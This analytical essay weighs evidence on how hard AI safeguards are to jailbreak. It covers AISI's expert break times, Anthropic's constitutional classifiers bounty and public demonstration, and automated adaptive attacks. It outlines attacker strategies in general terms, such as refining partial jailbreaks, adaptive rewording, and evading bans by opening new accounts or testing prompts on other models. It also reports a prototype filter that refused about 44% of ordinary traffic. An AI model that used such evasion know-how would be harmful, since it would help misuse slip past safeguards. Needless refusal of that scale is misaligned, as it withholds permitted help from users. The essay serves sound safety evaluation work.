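AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. The institute's testers posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried to break. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

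AISI compares two leading systems that were released six months apart and tested on biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's, roughly a 40-fold increase.

AISI measured how long an expert took to find an attack that made the model comply with a high share of the requests its developer had trained it to refuse. This time doesn't reflect whether the model's answers were accurate. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

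The two times also measure different kinds of work. The first system had a publicly known weakness, so the expert only had to find the attack and apply it. For the second, the expert had to develop a new attack, which took seven hours. Anyone who later obtained that attack could skip most of that work.

Davies, who presented the same comparison in his talk, called time a "pretty rough metric". AISI gives only one time per system, and an expert may get lucky or spend a day on a bad idea. If an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, a single time of seven hours would be consistent with a true average anywhere from about two hours to more than 270 hours. Two equally robust systems would also produce times at least 42 times apart in about one comparison out of 20. The second system was probably harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain.

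### The same model in another domain

The time can vary almost as much within one model. Davies gives an example in which his team needed about five hours to break a model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. He also found large differences between developers, with some of their latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. (FAR.AI found a similar split in July 2026, when two of four models broke for under $300 each and the other two held.)

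The same assumption of a constant chance per minute gives a rough detection power for a short session. If an expert needs T hours on average, a session of t hours finds the jailbreak with probability

1 − e^(−t/T).

The last column of the table assumes that the user works at a tenth of the expert's speed.

| Target | Expert's average time | Power of half an hour, expert | Power of half an hour, slower user |
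|---|---|---|---|
| Less defended domains in Davies's example | 10 minutes | 95% | 26% |
| Less defended developer's model | 30 minutes | 63% | 10% |
| Biological misuse in Davies's example | 5 hours | 10% | 1% |
| Second system in AISI's comparison | 7 hours | 7% | 0.7% |

Someone who was 90% sure that the last system was breakable should still be 89% sure after an expert fails for half an hour, and 89.9% sure after the slower user fails.

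Even these powers are probably too high for the harder targets. People usually build a new jailbreak in stages, so the first half hour is much less likely to produce one than the tenth hour. The factor of ten for the slower user is also a guess. A user who knows a public attack might be as fast as the expert, while another might never think of that attack.

AISI offers two explanations for the differences between domains. First, developers build some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, for only one category of misuse. Second, a category with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, because a filter can block more requests without annoying ordinary users. For example, many people have an innocent reason to ask how a piece of malware works, but few have one to ask how to make a pathogen more transmissible.

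The user in the example asked about a nerve agent, ransomware and a forged prescription, and may have met three quite different levels of protection without being able to tell. A refusal or a failure to refuse in one domain is therefore weak evidence about the others. When a model comes out with a system card that reports strong safeguards, people often post offensive output from it soon afterwards. Davies points out that the system card and the posts can both be accurate, because the developer focused on a narrow set of requests and the posts are about something else.

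A model's general ability is also a weak guide to its robustness. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their robustness in the 2025 agent competition it supported, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defenses. Those defenses are less effective for models with downloadable weights, because an attacker can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off any filters.

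Protection can be uneven even within one category. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Informal probing across many subjects has a reasonable chance of finding such gaps.

### A prize for breaking the classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the input and output filters described earlier, are the best documented of the defenses that take hours to break. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content that a language model uses to generate their training data.

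In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues paid people to attack a prototype. They chose 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The user in the example, who sent 27 messages, might have counted as active.

The participants had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak worked on, and paid $95,000 in total. It told participants how the system was built. For most of the program, they could also submit an attack, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

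A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts, which the researchers had drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if its score was at least half that of a typical answer from the model without safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They divided each person's usage log into blocks of time, counted the active blocks, and adjusted the total to match hours that some participants had reported. Anthropic's more cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours" matches the low end of the interval. The average active participant spent about 26 hours, roughly 50 times as long as the half-hour session.

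None of the 113 reports unlocked all ten questions. Nine unlocked more than six at the half-detail standard. When an answer had to be about as detailed as one from an unguarded model, no report unlocked more than five, and no participant unlocked more than six across all their reports.

One report had seemed to succeed completely, but the researchers traced its success to a deployment error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count it against the classifiers, which is fair in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker could still have used the error.

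### What the first result justified believing

If we assume the participants would find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at 3/4,720, or about one per 1,570 hours of their combined work. With the low estimate of hours, the bound is about one per 1,080. A system that such a group breaks once every 1,000 hours on average would have less than a 1% chance of going unbroken for 4,720 hours, compared with 62% for a system it breaks once every 10,000 hours.

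The result was good evidence that a universal jailbreak of this prototype was hard for this sort of crowd to find, and far stronger evidence than any informal session could provide. It didn't show that no such jailbreak existed, and Sharma and colleagues didn't claim that it did. They also warned that their participants represented only some of the people who might attack a model.

The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Many of its refusals therefore had nothing to do with recognizing weapons, and the result doesn't necessarily hold for a version that people would want to use.

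Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the goal itself because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The researchers answer that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten independent steps that each require a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

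That argument is fairly convincing for a novice attempting a long process, but not for an expert who is missing one piece of information. Attackers can also improve partial jailbreaks. Anthropic later reported that government testers from AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had built a system that automatically refined a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Willison was right that the nine reports with more than six answers deserved attention.

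### Seven days in public

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. A second participant's jailbreak was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last question. The other two participants' jailbreaks didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

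If the demonstration had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have reported a second clean result, based on perhaps 2,600 hours of attacks if participants spread their time evenly. Any clean result from a search that ends while attackers are still trying has the same weakness, because they might have succeeded with more time.

The success showed that a system of this type could have a universal jailbreak, but it did little to change the estimated difficulty of finding one. If the systems in both tests were equally hard to break, and people found exactly one universal jailbreak in the combined 8,420 hours, there was a 44% chance that it would turn up in the demonstration. A reader who had understood the first result as "less than one per 1,570 hours" had little reason to be surprised by one in 3,700 hours.

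The systems may not have been equally hard to break, though. The demonstration covered only chemical weapons, as did an improved set of classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests, so it probably used something closer to those. Counting all four people who got through every question makes equal difficulty look less likely, because if the systems were equally hard, all four would have come from the demonstration less than 4% of the time.

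Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to build a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

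### The crowd's hours and the finder's hours

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, reports further tests of the original design and three newer ones. Participants again had eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them at half the detail of an unguarded model's, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by participants |
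|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the original design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. That figure counts only the time of people who succeeded, as does AISI's seven hours. The figure of one jailbreak in 3,700 hours also includes the time of everyone who failed. A developer can therefore truthfully report thousands of hours of testing for a system that a talented specialist could break in a working week.

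The final system first checks every exchange with a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activity and needs very little compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combines the two classifiers' scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 44% for the 2025 prototype. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system, and the only high-risk vulnerability they discovered took 30 hours to find.

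*Constitutional Classifiers++* presents this as the strongest robustness of the four systems, but the counts are too small to establish the ranking. If the final system had been no better than the original design, there would have been about a 15% chance that it had at most one of the two systems' 14 combined vulnerabilities, and a 32% chance that it had no universal jailbreak. These figures assume that the queries in the two tests were written with equal skill, which is doubtful because different people took part under different conditions.

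The researchers also cite the 30 hours as the longest minimum discovery time for any of the systems. But with only one vulnerability, the minimum is the time taken to find it. The fastest of 13 discoveries will nearly always be quicker than a typical one, even when the systems are equally strong.

The evidence better supports the claim that the final system protects comparably well with far fewer refusals and at much lower cost. In a separate test, combining a probe with another classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, but the test used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attackers, who couldn't adapt to the new defense.

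The third system in the table shows that results can depend on who the attackers are. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Experts working outside the program then found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, states that nobody had found one for the final system as of January 2026.

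### Attacks that learn from each refusal

Automated tools matter because they can now do some of the work that takes experts hours, including adapting each prompt to the last response. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* compared four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted nearly all the static attacks, which disguise the text of a request in a fixed way. Most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

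A user who pastes in a few well-known jailbreaks is making static attacks, which a recent model would be expected to resist whether or not it is robust. Rewording a request after each refusal is adaptive, but the user takes only a handful of steps and learns little from each one, because a reply like "I can't help with that" gives hardly any indication of which change would bring the next prompt closer to success.

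In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. Automation is making expert hours a less stable measure of safeguard strength, because an attack that takes a specialist a week by hand might take an afternoon of supervision with suitable software, even if the safeguards haven't changed. AISI's comparison covers systems released in 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show how long a current system would take to break.

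### What the extra effort is worth

Developers don't dispute that experts can break their safeguards, but they argue that the safeguards can still be useful. Anthropic argues that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks hard to produce, that most jailbreaks are narrow, and that other layers of defense limit the damage from those that get through.

A safeguard that takes 30 hours to break would plausibly deter most people who might misuse a model. Someone acting on impulse is unlikely to spend that long, and many people wouldn't succeed if they did. But 30 hours is not much time for a criminal group or a government, so the safeguard would do more to reduce the number of attackers than to stop the most capable ones.

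The protection also depends on the jailbreak staying secret. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks scores how easily a technique can be discovered separately from how much effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack. A technique gets the lowest discoverability score if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the highest if it is already public. A jailbreak that took weeks to find could therefore move from the lowest discoverability score to the highest on the day someone posts it.

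Once someone reports a bypass, developers can try to block it. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered the exposed behavior low-risk, since weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it trained a new classifier within weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles an attacker who knows about the fix and tries to work around it.

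Delay still has some value. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious users getting practical access to it. During that time, governments and companies can prepare, for example by fixing software that a new model could attack. The buffer is temporary, because building a model with any given capability keeps getting cheaper, and some of those models will have weak safeguards or none.

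Monitoring and account bans should work best against people who need many attempts. Participants attacking the final classifier system averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or roughly 3,400 in 30 hours. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of getting the account banned, an attacker would have a 3% chance of avoiding a ban for all 3,400, while a casual user who sent 27 messages would have a 97% chance.

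However, a banned attacker may open another account and continue with what they have learned. At the same rate, an attacker making 3,400 attempts would lose between three and four accounts on average. That is a real obstacle if each account requires a verified identity, but a minor nuisance if it requires only a new email address. An attacker can also develop prompts on a different model first and try only the most promising ones on the target.

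The one in 1,000 figure is invented, because Anthropic describes its misuse monitoring without giving the share of persistent attackers it catches or how quickly. The demonstration didn't test this either, since it ran without the investigations and updates that the company would use against real attackers. Bans may well add a lot to the 30 hours, but these tests don't show how much.
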